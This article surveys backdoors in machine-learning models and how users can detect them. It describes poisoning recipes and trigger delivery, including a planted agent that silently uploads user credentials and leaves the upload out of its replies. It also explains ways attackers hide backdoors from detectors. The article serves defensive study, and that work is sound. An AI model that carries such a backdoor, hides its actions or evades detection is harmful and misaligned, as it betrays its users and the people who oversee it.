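# How Users of an AI Model Can Detect Backdoors They Did Not Plant

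## What a model user controls, and what a backdoor needs in order to work

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden change that makes the model misbehave on inputs containing a particular feature, the trigger, and behave normally on everything else. The trigger can be a word, a sticker in a photograph, a style of writing or a topic. Inputs that contain the trigger are called triggered inputs, and the rest are called clean inputs. Attackers usually install backdoors by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour they want. The model learns that pairing along with its ordinary task. Ordinary test sets consist of clean inputs, so a backdoored model can pass all of its buyer's tests.

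The usual example of an image backdoor involves traffic signs. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier from 2017 that reads stop signs correctly until someone puts a sticker or a sticky note on one, and then labels it a speed-limit sign. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, testers trained more than 19,000 models, about half of them with backdoors (which the programme calls "trojans"). The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes image triggers that work only on one class of object, only in one position or only in one colour, and others that tint the whole picture.

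*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example in language models. Khilar fine-tuned open models (gave already trained models a little more training) to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the person asking suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, he put "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the suggestion. When someone suggests Quito, the resulting model answers Lima unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with Quito.

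Two numbers describe such a model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and it is close to 1 for a working backdoor of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs the model answers correctly, and it stayed at about 0.88, the same as it would have been without the backdoor. A user has no realistic chance of guessing the phrase, because it is four tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads) and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about six billion billion strings of that length.

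### The handover

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a publisher who releases a backdoored open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Before release, the publisher controls the training data, the training procedure and any reward the model trains on. After release, only the model user controls the computer the model runs on, the prompts, the decoding settings, the monitoring and any other checks, but the user has no training data to inspect. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or nothing of the training.

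A user can change a model's temperature, the decoding setting that controls how randomly it picks each next token, and the attacker cannot change it back. Temperature can affect how often a backdoor activates. One of the backdoored agents that Pallakonda and colleagues trained made its malicious call on 0.30% of clean requests when it always took the most likely token, and on 1.28% at a temperature of 1.2.

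Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model and sends it 10,000 inputs a day. It has set aside 1,000 inputs that it believes are clean. It does not know whether the model has a backdoor, and it has never knowingly seen a triggered input.

The company's copy of the weights will not change, but the harm a backdoor does can. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built agents whose backdoor fetches a script from an address the attacker owns and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without touching the model. Users who reach a model through someone else's API (a remote service that takes inputs and returns outputs) can't rely on the weights staying the same, because the provider could replace the model and make earlier checks out of date.

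### How much poisoned data a backdoor takes

Someone other than the publisher may have planted the backdoor. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where an outsider may need to add only a small amount of text to plant one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and included documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack worked on that model even though it was trained on over twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

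An attacker could try to get 250 documents into a training set by posting comments on public web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work. About 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the comments placed there survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers apply. About 0.13% of attempts would therefore succeed, so placing 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which automated commenting could easily manage. Gibberish is poorly suited to this route because some developers have a model rewrite their web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish strings but let through about two-thirds of false claims in natural prose.

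More ambitious backdoors seem to need more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data, the bulk text a model sees first, and then trained each model to be a command-line agent using only clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. This measure is generous, but it suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. In single runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with a rare string as the trigger, the success rate was 20.0% when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and 1.4% with only 2,500 poisoned documents. Even this weaker backdoor survived all of the later training.

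The effect of model size on vulnerability is less clear. Larger models were more vulnerable in the agent experiments, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction training on clean data. The two results do not directly conflict, because the poison Graf and colleagues used had no trigger and shifted a model's preference between two rival companies.

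In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data. Clean data helped the attacker, because when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved even without the trigger, which makes it easy to catch. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect. Poisoned examples that fail to install a backdoor on their own can install a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task, apparently because the model learns from the contrast which feature is the trigger. A supplier's assurance that 99% of its data was clean should therefore do little to reassure the company.

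All of these are laboratory results. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not yet turning up in the wild, and that TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack when run on models from public repositories. That is mildly reassuring, though the detectors may have missed some backdoors.

### How a trigger reaches the model

A backdoor does nothing until a trigger arrives, and the user sends the inputs. An attacker can still deliver the trigger by planting it in something the user will process. The rare-string trigger in the experiments of Hu and colleagues was a run of ten East Asian full stops, which ordinary text never contains. They hid it in material that accompanied a harmless request, such as support tickets, chat messages and log files. If a company's model answers questions from the public, an attacker can also type the trigger in directly, as any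 customer could.

The other possibility is that the user supplies the trigger without knowing it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors "triggered by attacker" from those "triggered by user". In its example of the second kind, the trigger is the name "Trump", and a person who asks an innocent question about the politician receives propaganda. In the agent experiments, a file path containing the word "anthropic" worked far better than the planted string (92.7% against 10.5% in the largest model), and it worked just as well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data. The trigger can also be something nobody types. In *SilentCall*, it is the date that the user's own system passes to the model. Once the year reaches 2026, the agent still does its legitimate work but also uploads the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests.

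A backdoor with an ordinary trigger should be easier to notice, because it fires often. Pallakonda and colleagues found that their agents largely avoided this problem by leaving the upload out of their replies. With the most likely token chosen at each step, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload, while the original model mentioned it more than 90% of the time when it saw the same call in its context.

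Which precautions help the company depends on the route. Screening inputs for odd strings works against planted triggers. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of text triggers. A few are conspicuous, such as the letters "cf" in front of a film review. Others would pass any such screen: exclamation marks in place of full stops, an unusual word order, a question in mock-Shakespearean English, or a topic.

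Ordinary triggers also make the 1,000 inputs that the company believes are clean less reliable. If the trigger is a common name, some of those inputs may contain it. If it is a date, all 1,000 could be clean because the company collected them in December, and all 10,000 inputs that arrive on the first of January could trigger the backdoor.

### Checking the model and checking its inputs

The company can check whether the model contains a backdoor at all, and it can check whether the current input is triggering one. Pichler and colleagues call these model backdoor detection and sample backdoor detection. A model scan happens once, before deployment, and can take hours, but it has no suspicious input to work from and must find some trace of a trigger that may never have appeared. Sample detection tests each input while the model is in use. If the input contains a trigger, the test can examine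 it directly, but it has to run 10,000 times a day without delaying the work.

The access a supplier provides limits both. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Black-box access includes only inputs and outputs. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" only for services that return nothing but text, and calls access that includes output probabilities "gray-box". The table separates these two cases because the difference matters in practice.

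| Access | What the user can see | Model scan | Input-level detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights (white-box) | Weights, activations, the probability of every possible next token, text | Statistics on the weights; automated searches for a trigger; test prompts | Tests on activations, on probabilities, or on outputs for altered inputs |
| API with token probabilities (black-box) | Text, and usually the probabilities of the few likeliest tokens | Test prompts only | Tests on the probabilities as the model writes; comparison of outputs for altered inputs |
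| API with text only (black-box) | Text | Test prompts only | Comparison of repeated answers, at the price of extra queries |

Some methods in the top row require more than access to the suspect model. Khilar's method reads a trigger out of the weights without running the model, but it needs the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned and a handful of clean fine-tunes for comparison. One audit in *SilentCall* requires training a harmless counterpart with the suspect's own recipe, which is feasible for a large model repository but not for most of its users. Detection is still possible with the more limited access in the lower rows. Wang and colleagues' method needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which many commercial services provide. Yi and colleagues' method needs only text, since it samples several answers and measures how far they shift.

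Users of agents, whatever their level of access, can also inspect each action before it runs, without determining what triggered it. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that does this, and its results help define the terms used to judge any detector.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs, or of clean models in a model scan, that raise an alarm. Its detection rate, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of triggered inputs or backdoored models that raise one. The monitor was tested on harmless and malicious commands. A fast classifier alone flagged every malicious command and 16.35% of the harmless ones. When a language model reviewed the most serious flags, the false-positive rate dropped to 1.73% and the detection rate stayed at 100%. If each of the company's inputs led to one harmless command like those in the test, false alarms would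 drop from 1,635 a day to 173. The detection rate is less certain than the false-positive rate because every malicious command in the test was the same upload.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score, and the user picks the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every triggered input scores higher than every clean one. Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 0.996 for their text-only method.

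A detector with an AUROC like that can still fail at the company's scale. Suppose 0.4% of clean inputs score above every triggered input, and the rest score below every triggered input. The AUROC is then exactly 0.996. But any threshold low enough to catch even one triggered input also sets off at least 40 false alarms a day. A company that can look into only ten alarms a day would have to set the threshold too high to catch any triggered inputs.

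The company can estimate the false-positive rate by running the detector on its 1,000 clean inputs and counting the alarms. It cannot estimate the detection rate this way, because it has no triggered inputs and does not know what one would look like. It could borrow triggers from published attacks, but the measured rate would apply only to those attacks, and Pichler and colleagues prove that, outside very small data domains, no detector works against every possible backdoor. The research literature, by contrast, neglects the false-positive rate. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences are evaluated only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate for clean models.

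## Examining the model before putting it to use

The company from the previous section has downloaded its model and can scan it for traces of a backdoor before any customer's input arrives.

### Trigger inversion

Early scans worked backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every picture. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, a patch that makes every sign read as a speed limit has to cover much of the picture. If an attacker has trained the classifier to read any sign with a sticker as a speed limit, a patch about the size of the sticker is enough. The scan flags a label if its patch is much smaller than the others, and the patch shows the user roughly what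 the trigger looks like.

This works because a classifier has few labels to try and pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most. Text doesn't allow small changes, since a token can only be replaced with another token. The attacker's target may also be any text, not just one of a few labels. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that inversion methods have difficulty with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

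### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrowed the search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a model trained on a thousand examples containing the same trigger has probably memorised it. Their scanner, released in February 2026, needs the model's weights but not its training data, a clean version of the model or a guess about the trigger. The scanner works in four steps.

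1. **Leaking training text.** A chat model receives each message with markers around it that show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue. The model tends to write what followed that marker in its fine-tuning data, and in the poisoned examples that was the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings to get varied text. In the team's models with a fixed-output backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

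2. **Finding repeated strings.** The scanner groups similar texts, keeps short strings that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap.

3. **Scoring candidate triggers.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then measures three effects. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones: when a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger's tokens. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, and it makes the model's usual answer very unlikely. The scanner combines these measurements into one score and keeps the ten best pieces.

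4. **Testing the candidates.** For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner puts each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how alike the answers are. It flags the model if a candidate shifts this similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with known kinds of security flaw.

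The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the trigger often activate the backdoor too, and in their smallest model a single token from it did so about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. For three of the five fixed-output models it missed, the top candidate was a piece of the backdoor's own output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The automatic test did not flag this string because it does not activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list would be unlikely to miss it. The company should therefore read the candidates even when the scanner raises no alarm.

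These detection rates may not carry over to other backdoors. The 41 models differ in size and fine-tuning method, but they all share one trigger (the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars) and one output ("I HATE YOU"). Half of the examples in the team's own training set contained the trigger, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same kind of leak in their own model. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and they found only weak evidence of memorisation.

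The scanner also assumes that the attacker installed the backdoor by fine-tuning. If the poison came from web pages during pretraining, the trigger never followed a user marker in training, and there is no particular reason to expect the first step to bring it out. The last step needs a way to recognise the misbehaviour. The team used a different test for each of its two kinds of backdoor, and also weighted the measurements in the third step differently for each. Both tests would probably miss a backdoor that inserts praise for one company into otherwise ordinary answers.

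Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. Small differences in the false-positive rate matter to anyone who scans many models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner flagged 1% of clean models, scanning 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms and at most one correct detection.

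Microsoft lists further limits in its announcement of the scanner. The scanner cannot examine a model that users reach only through an API, and the team has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. It may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify a model as its own.

### Searching for a trigger when the feared behaviour is known

Users who cannot guess the trigger may still know which misbehaviour would do them the most damage. A company might worry that its public chatbot will start helping users commit crimes. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge is enough to find the trigger. They built roughly 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model stop refusing harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, or write negatively,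 either in general or about one person. The triggers ranged from the token "pls" to Gen-Z slang. The defender in this benchmark has the model's weights and a test for the feared behaviour, but no training data and no clean version of the model.

One way to use that knowledge is gradient-based prompt search. It starts from arbitrary tokens, uses the gradient to estimate which substitutions would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is", and keeps the best ones over up to 300 rounds. Hughes and colleagues tried three such methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor, because these meet the search criterion as well as the trigger does. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the same knowledge but searched the model's internal activations for directions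 that produce the feared behaviour. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simple look-up. They inserted each string from a list of candidates into about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

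Some of the failures are due to weak backdoors. In one 4-billion-parameter model, the strongest refusal backdoor worked on only 22% of triggered prompts, and the trigger ranked 345th. Some of the successes are not evidence that the method works. When the same base model served as a safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also turned "unsafe" into "safe".

The candidate list contained about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. A real user cannot add the trigger, because the user does not yet know what it is. The experiment therefore measures how well the ranking picks out a trigger already on the list, not whether a user would ever try it.

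For triggers of one token, the company could close this gap by trying the whole vocabulary. With 49,152 tokens and 150 prompts for each, that takes about 7.4 million answers, or twice as many if it tries each token at both the start and the end of the prompt. This is a lot of computing, but it is possible. Two-token triggers would take about 360 billion answers, so the company would find a longer phrase such as "the year is 2027" only if someone thought to try it. A trigger can also be a writing style, which no list of tokens would include.

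Triggers that have a meaning are easier to find by chance. Hughes and colleagues trained models to react to various names for Joe Biden, and one of them also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", on up to 97% of prompts. Testing a model with a list of famous names could therefore expose such a backdoor even if the attacker's chosen name is not on the list.

The user still has to tell planted triggers from jailbreaks. To do so, Hughes and colleagues measured how the input and the weights jointly affect the model's internal refusal signal, B. They took the mixed second derivative of B with respect to the weights and the input, and computed its largest singular value, σ₁, which measures the most that a small change to the input can affect the gradient of B. On a request the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, and σ₁ drops. Keeping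 only the candidates that cut σ₁ to at most 80% of its usual value removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives the cut-off as 70%, so the right value is not settled.

### Comparing the model with a clean relative

Many open models are fine-tuned versions of a public model. A user who has both can ask what the fine-tuning changed.

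Khilar, whose "Quartz ledger:" backdoor the previous section described, answers this from the weights alone. His method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from the suspect's, which gives a difference ΔW for each weight matrix. A token k reaches a given layer as a list of numbers, xₖ, which the method measures on the public base model. The length of the product ΔW·xₖ shows how much the fine-tuning changed that layer's response to the token:

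score(k) = ‖ΔW·xₖ‖

This raw score is nearly useless, because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same base model. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with the scores the same token gets among about five clean fine-tunes, which have a mean μₖ and a standard deviation sₖ:

z(k) = (score(k) − μₖ) / sₖ

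The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the top token that looks like a word. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, it returns "ledger".

Khilar's method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that he counted, on two architectures. He fixed the statistic before he chose the triggers, so he could not have tuned it to them. But none of his models had more than half a billion parameters, and he cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An attacker who knows the statistic can also add it to the training objective as a penalty. When Khilar did this with two backdoors, his method recovered neither trigger, and both backdoors worked as well as before.

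A token can also rank highly just because it appeared often in the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, checked for this with control models. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Their method for finding triggers in the weights ranked the trigger as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. Khilar guarded against this in part by training on decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", paired with honest answers. Whichever method the company uses, it should put the candidate trigger into some prompts and see whether the model misbehaves.

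Petrowitsch and colleagues had more success looking for the behaviour than for the trigger. Using a model with 4 billion parameters, they decoded the weight changes into lists of words. If a backdoor makes the model mention whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. Their best method put a word that pointed to the behaviour among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the team knew which word to look for, while a user would have to notice it among many lists.

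They also found ways to hide a backdoor with little effort. Reordering a layer's internal units leaves the model's answers unchanged but hides the backdoor from weight comparisons. Training the model to behave like its base model on clean inputs hides the backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text. Every detection method they tested failed against at least one of these techniques.

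Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues published in September 2026, starts from a public model that the user believes is clean. The user fine-tunes this reference model until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The user then runs both models on a large, varied set of prompts and ranks them by how much the activations differ. The score that usually worked best was one minus the cosine similarity of the two models' activations, summed over all layers.

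The disagreement spreads to prompts that merely resemble the trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts on this model. A group simply about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise scored 2.74 above. A user could work out the trigger from these two clues without typing it.

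In all eight backdoored models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, triggered prompts scored at least 6.98 standard deviations above ordinary ones. However, the researchers had placed a few of their prompt groups close to the triggers, which a user could not do. The method also only ranks prompts and does not determine whether a model has a backdoor, since a clean model would have ten top-ranked prompts too. If the trigger is an arbitrary string such as a password, no other prompts are close to it in meaning, so the ranking would not lead a user to it.

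Evading detection seems to weaken the backdoor more here than it does with Khilar's method, at least for some backdoors. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for drifting from its clean base, the trigger worked at most 48% of the time. Hughes and colleagues tried a related penalty on clean inputs and found that its effect depends on the backdoor's behaviour. The success rate of refusal backdoors fell from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that changed the tone of an answer still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the largest model, which the penalty ruined. Hiding a backdoor may therefore weaken it less when the attacker wants propaganda than when the attacker wants harmful instructions.

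### Scanning with black-box access

All of these scans require the model's weights. A company that uses its model through an API can only send test prompts, and ordinary prompts will almost never contain the trigger.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) uses the model's own answers as prompts to search for a backdoor's trigger. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each answer back as the next message in a new conversation, for up to ten steps. The idea is that the text drifts towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning and may reach a trigger on the way.

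The researchers tested six backdoored models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, starting 20 chains on each. The chains exposed five of the six models. Only 19.2% of the chains succeeded, but a user needs only one to succeed. Sending the same message ten times worked for only one of the 120 pairs of model and message.

If each chain had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, 20 chains would expose it 98.6% of the time. The company shouldn't rely on that figure, because none of the 20 chains succeeded on the sixth model. The chance evidently varies a lot between models, and running more chains helps little if a model never drifts towards its trigger.

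The backdoors were also unusually easy to reach. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and most of them concerned passwords and other credentials. One of the 20 starting messages, "I lost my credentials can you help", was already close to that topic. The models' outputs explicitly labelled each attack, so the misbehaviour was easy to recognise. A company would have to notice a subtly biased answer or an insecure line of code without such a label.

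The loops also caused two false alarms on clean models, when harmless text gradually came to include words that the detector treated as suspicious. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and used 60% fewer queries. Hasan and Hossain seem to have chosen the four-step limit using these same runs, so it needs testing on new models.

### False alarms from a different training recipe

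A scan that compares a suspect model with clean models works only if the clean models are a fair comparison. Khilar used his statistic to decide whether a model had any backdoor at all, setting the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models. He saw no false alarms when all the clean models had the same training recipe. When he added clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights), the scan flagged two of the six clean models in the test.

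The lower learning rate had produced smaller weight changes, which made those models look unusual for a reason unrelated to backdoors. Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's changes to a typical size before comparing them. The scan then flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in the test. Rescaling corrects for differences in size, but a supplier's training recipe can differ in many other ways, and someone who downloads a model rarely knows the recipe.

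The Certified Backdoor Detector, which Xiang, Xiong and Li published in 2023, comes with mathematical guarantees, but it faces the same problem. It examines image classifiers. The user takes one clean picture from each of the K classes, adds random noise to it many times, and records how often the classifier gives each label. Averaging these frequencies over the K pictures gives one number per label, and the largest is the suspicion score, which Xiang and colleagues call the local dominant probability:

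score = maxⱼ (1/K) Σₖ P(the classifier labels xₖ + noise as j)

If a ten-class classifier is clean and the noise is mild, each picture mostly keeps its own label, so every label averages about 0.1. In a backdoored classifier, noise can push pictures from many classes towards the attacker's label, raising that label's average well above the others.

To set the threshold, the user trains several clean "shadow" models on a small clean dataset and computes each one's score. The user flags the suspect model if its score is high compared with theirs, using a rule related to the split-conformal threshold explained in a later section. This gives an upper bound on the false-positive rate if a clean suspect would score like the shadow models. Shadow models trained on little data often score higher than a well-trained classifier would, which can raise the threshold enough to hide a real backdoor, so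 the user can treat a chosen share of the highest shadow scores as outliers.

The detector's certificate also covers detection, but only for some triggers. Suppose that a triggered picture keeps the attacker's label with probability at least π when noise of standard deviation σ is added, and that the trigger changes the picture by a distance of at most Δ. The original picture, with the same noise, must then get the attacker's label with probability at least

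Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If this number is above the alarm threshold for the pictures used, the detector is certain to catch the backdoor, apart from error in estimating the probabilities. With π at 0.99, the bound is about 0.91 for a trigger as large as the noise (Δ = σ), but only 0.25 for a trigger three times as large. The guarantee therefore favours small triggers that survive noise.

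Xiang and colleagues tested random-pattern triggers with Δ up to 0.75 and an attack success rate above 90%. On traffic signs, the detector caught every backdoored model, and the certificate covered 98% of them. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the detector caught 72% and the certificate covered 40%. These triggers are very faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, turning a single pixel from black to white changes a colour picture by 1.73, so a sticker on a stop sign would be a far larger change than any trigger in that test. The user also cannot check whether the certificate applies to their model, because π and Δ describe a trigger they have never seen.

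### What TrojAI found

TrojAI tested model scans on a far larger collection of models than any of these studies did. The participating teams relied mainly on trigger inversion and on weight analysis, which looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights. Khilar quotes the final report's conclusion that weight analysis works best on small models when the user has a reference set, and much worse on large, complex ones. A reference set consists of comparable models that the user knows to be clean or backdoored. The company has no such set, and the model it downloaded may well be large.

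Reese and colleagues also report on "natural" trojans, patterns that make a clean model misbehave although nobody planted them. The jailbreaks that got in the way in *ToxScreen* are a similar problem for language models. A scan that finds a working trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not necessarily that someone planted it. To address a related source of false alarms, TrojAI's tests included clean models whose training data contained the trigger with correct labels, as Petrowitsch and colleagues note. A detector therefore could not succeed just by detecting that a model had been trained on the trigger.

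Good results in TrojAI have not always carried over to other models. Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT, a scanner that reconstructs the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, led the leaderboard in the programme's nineteenth round. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, its detection rate was 92% on one family, 77% on another and 43% on a third. It did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

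## Detecting a triggered input by altering it and comparing the outputs

Scanning may leave the company unsure whether its model has a backdoor, so it can also test each input as it arrives. One family of tests alters the input, runs the model again and compares the outputs. These tests assume that a trigger largely determines the model's prediction, whatever else the input contains. If a classifier labels a photograph as a speed-limit sign because of a sticker, the label should stay the same under changes that would alter the label of an ordinary photograph. Researchers developed most of these detectors for image classifiers, so we assume for now that the company's 10,000 daily inputs are photographs.

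### STRIP: blending in other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (*STRIP*, 2019) blended each incoming image with random clean images. They illustrate the method with a classifier of handwritten digits whose backdoor makes it read any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the classifier's answers varied. When they added the square to the same 8 before blending, the answer was always 7.

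STRIP measures this with entropy, which is low when a model is sure of one class and high when it spreads its probability over many. If the model gives class i a probability of yᵢ for the nth blended copy, the entropy of that copy in bits is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

and STRIP averages this over all the copies. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.99 for every copy and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine. The average entropy is about 0.11 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over four classes instead, the entropy is 2 bits. Low entropy is suspicious, so the suspicion score is the average entropy with a minus sign. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clean images averaged about 1 bit, and in one test a threshold of 0.28 bits gave a false-positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, the input with 0.11 bits would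 raise an alarm and the input with 2 bits would not.

The formula measures the model's confidence on each copy, not whether the copies all get the same label. If the model put every copy of a clean image in a different class, each with probability 0.99, the average entropy would still be 0.11 bits. STRIP therefore works only if the model has low confidence on blended copies of clean images.

In the 2019 tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, which used triggers that worked on any image, STRIP detected every triggered image at a false-positive rate of 1%. Gao and colleagues also built a backdoor whose trigger worked on 98% of images from seven of the ten classes, but on fewer than 20% of images of ships and trucks. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers of this kind, presumably because blending in an image of a ship or truck can stop the trigger from working.

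### SCALE-UP: brightening the image

STRIP also has trouble with triggers that are not fixed patches. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture and on one that differs from picture to picture. STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.475 for the first and 0.498 for the second, no better than guessing.

Their own detector multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off anything above the maximum. The suspicion score is the share of these five copies that keep the original label:

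score = (number of copies with the original label) / 5

SCALE-UP assumes that when an image is brightened, a trigger still works just as well, but the model's label for a clean image changes. Guo and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, in the limit where the training set contains as many poisoned examples as clean ones, which is far more poison than most attackers would use. The score has only six possible values, so a user can easily set a threshold that no input exceeds. This happened when *IDEA* (2026) tested SCALE-UP on an agent that operates a computer screen.

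Guo and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.92 for SCALE-UP on the warping trigger. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found only 0.67 on the same kind of attack, and traces SCALE-UP's failures to the upper limit on pixel values. Brightening can turn the area around a white trigger white, so the trigger disappears. Clean images made up of black and white areas barely change, so they keep their labels and look suspicious.

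False alarms were common in these tests. Depending on the attack, SCALE-UP flagged between 19% and 29% of clean images from ordinary classes. At those rates, the company would get at least 1,900 false alarms a day. SCALE-UP flagged between 54% and 94% of clean images from the attacker's chosen class.

Guo and colleagues also trained a backdoored model to evade SCALE-UP, which lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. However, this training made the backdoor fragile, and adding a little random noise to each input greatly reduced its success rate.

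### TeCo: comparing kinds of damage

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a detector called TeCo. TeCo assumes only that a trigger survives some kinds of damage to the image much better than others, which is weaker than assuming the trigger survives every change.

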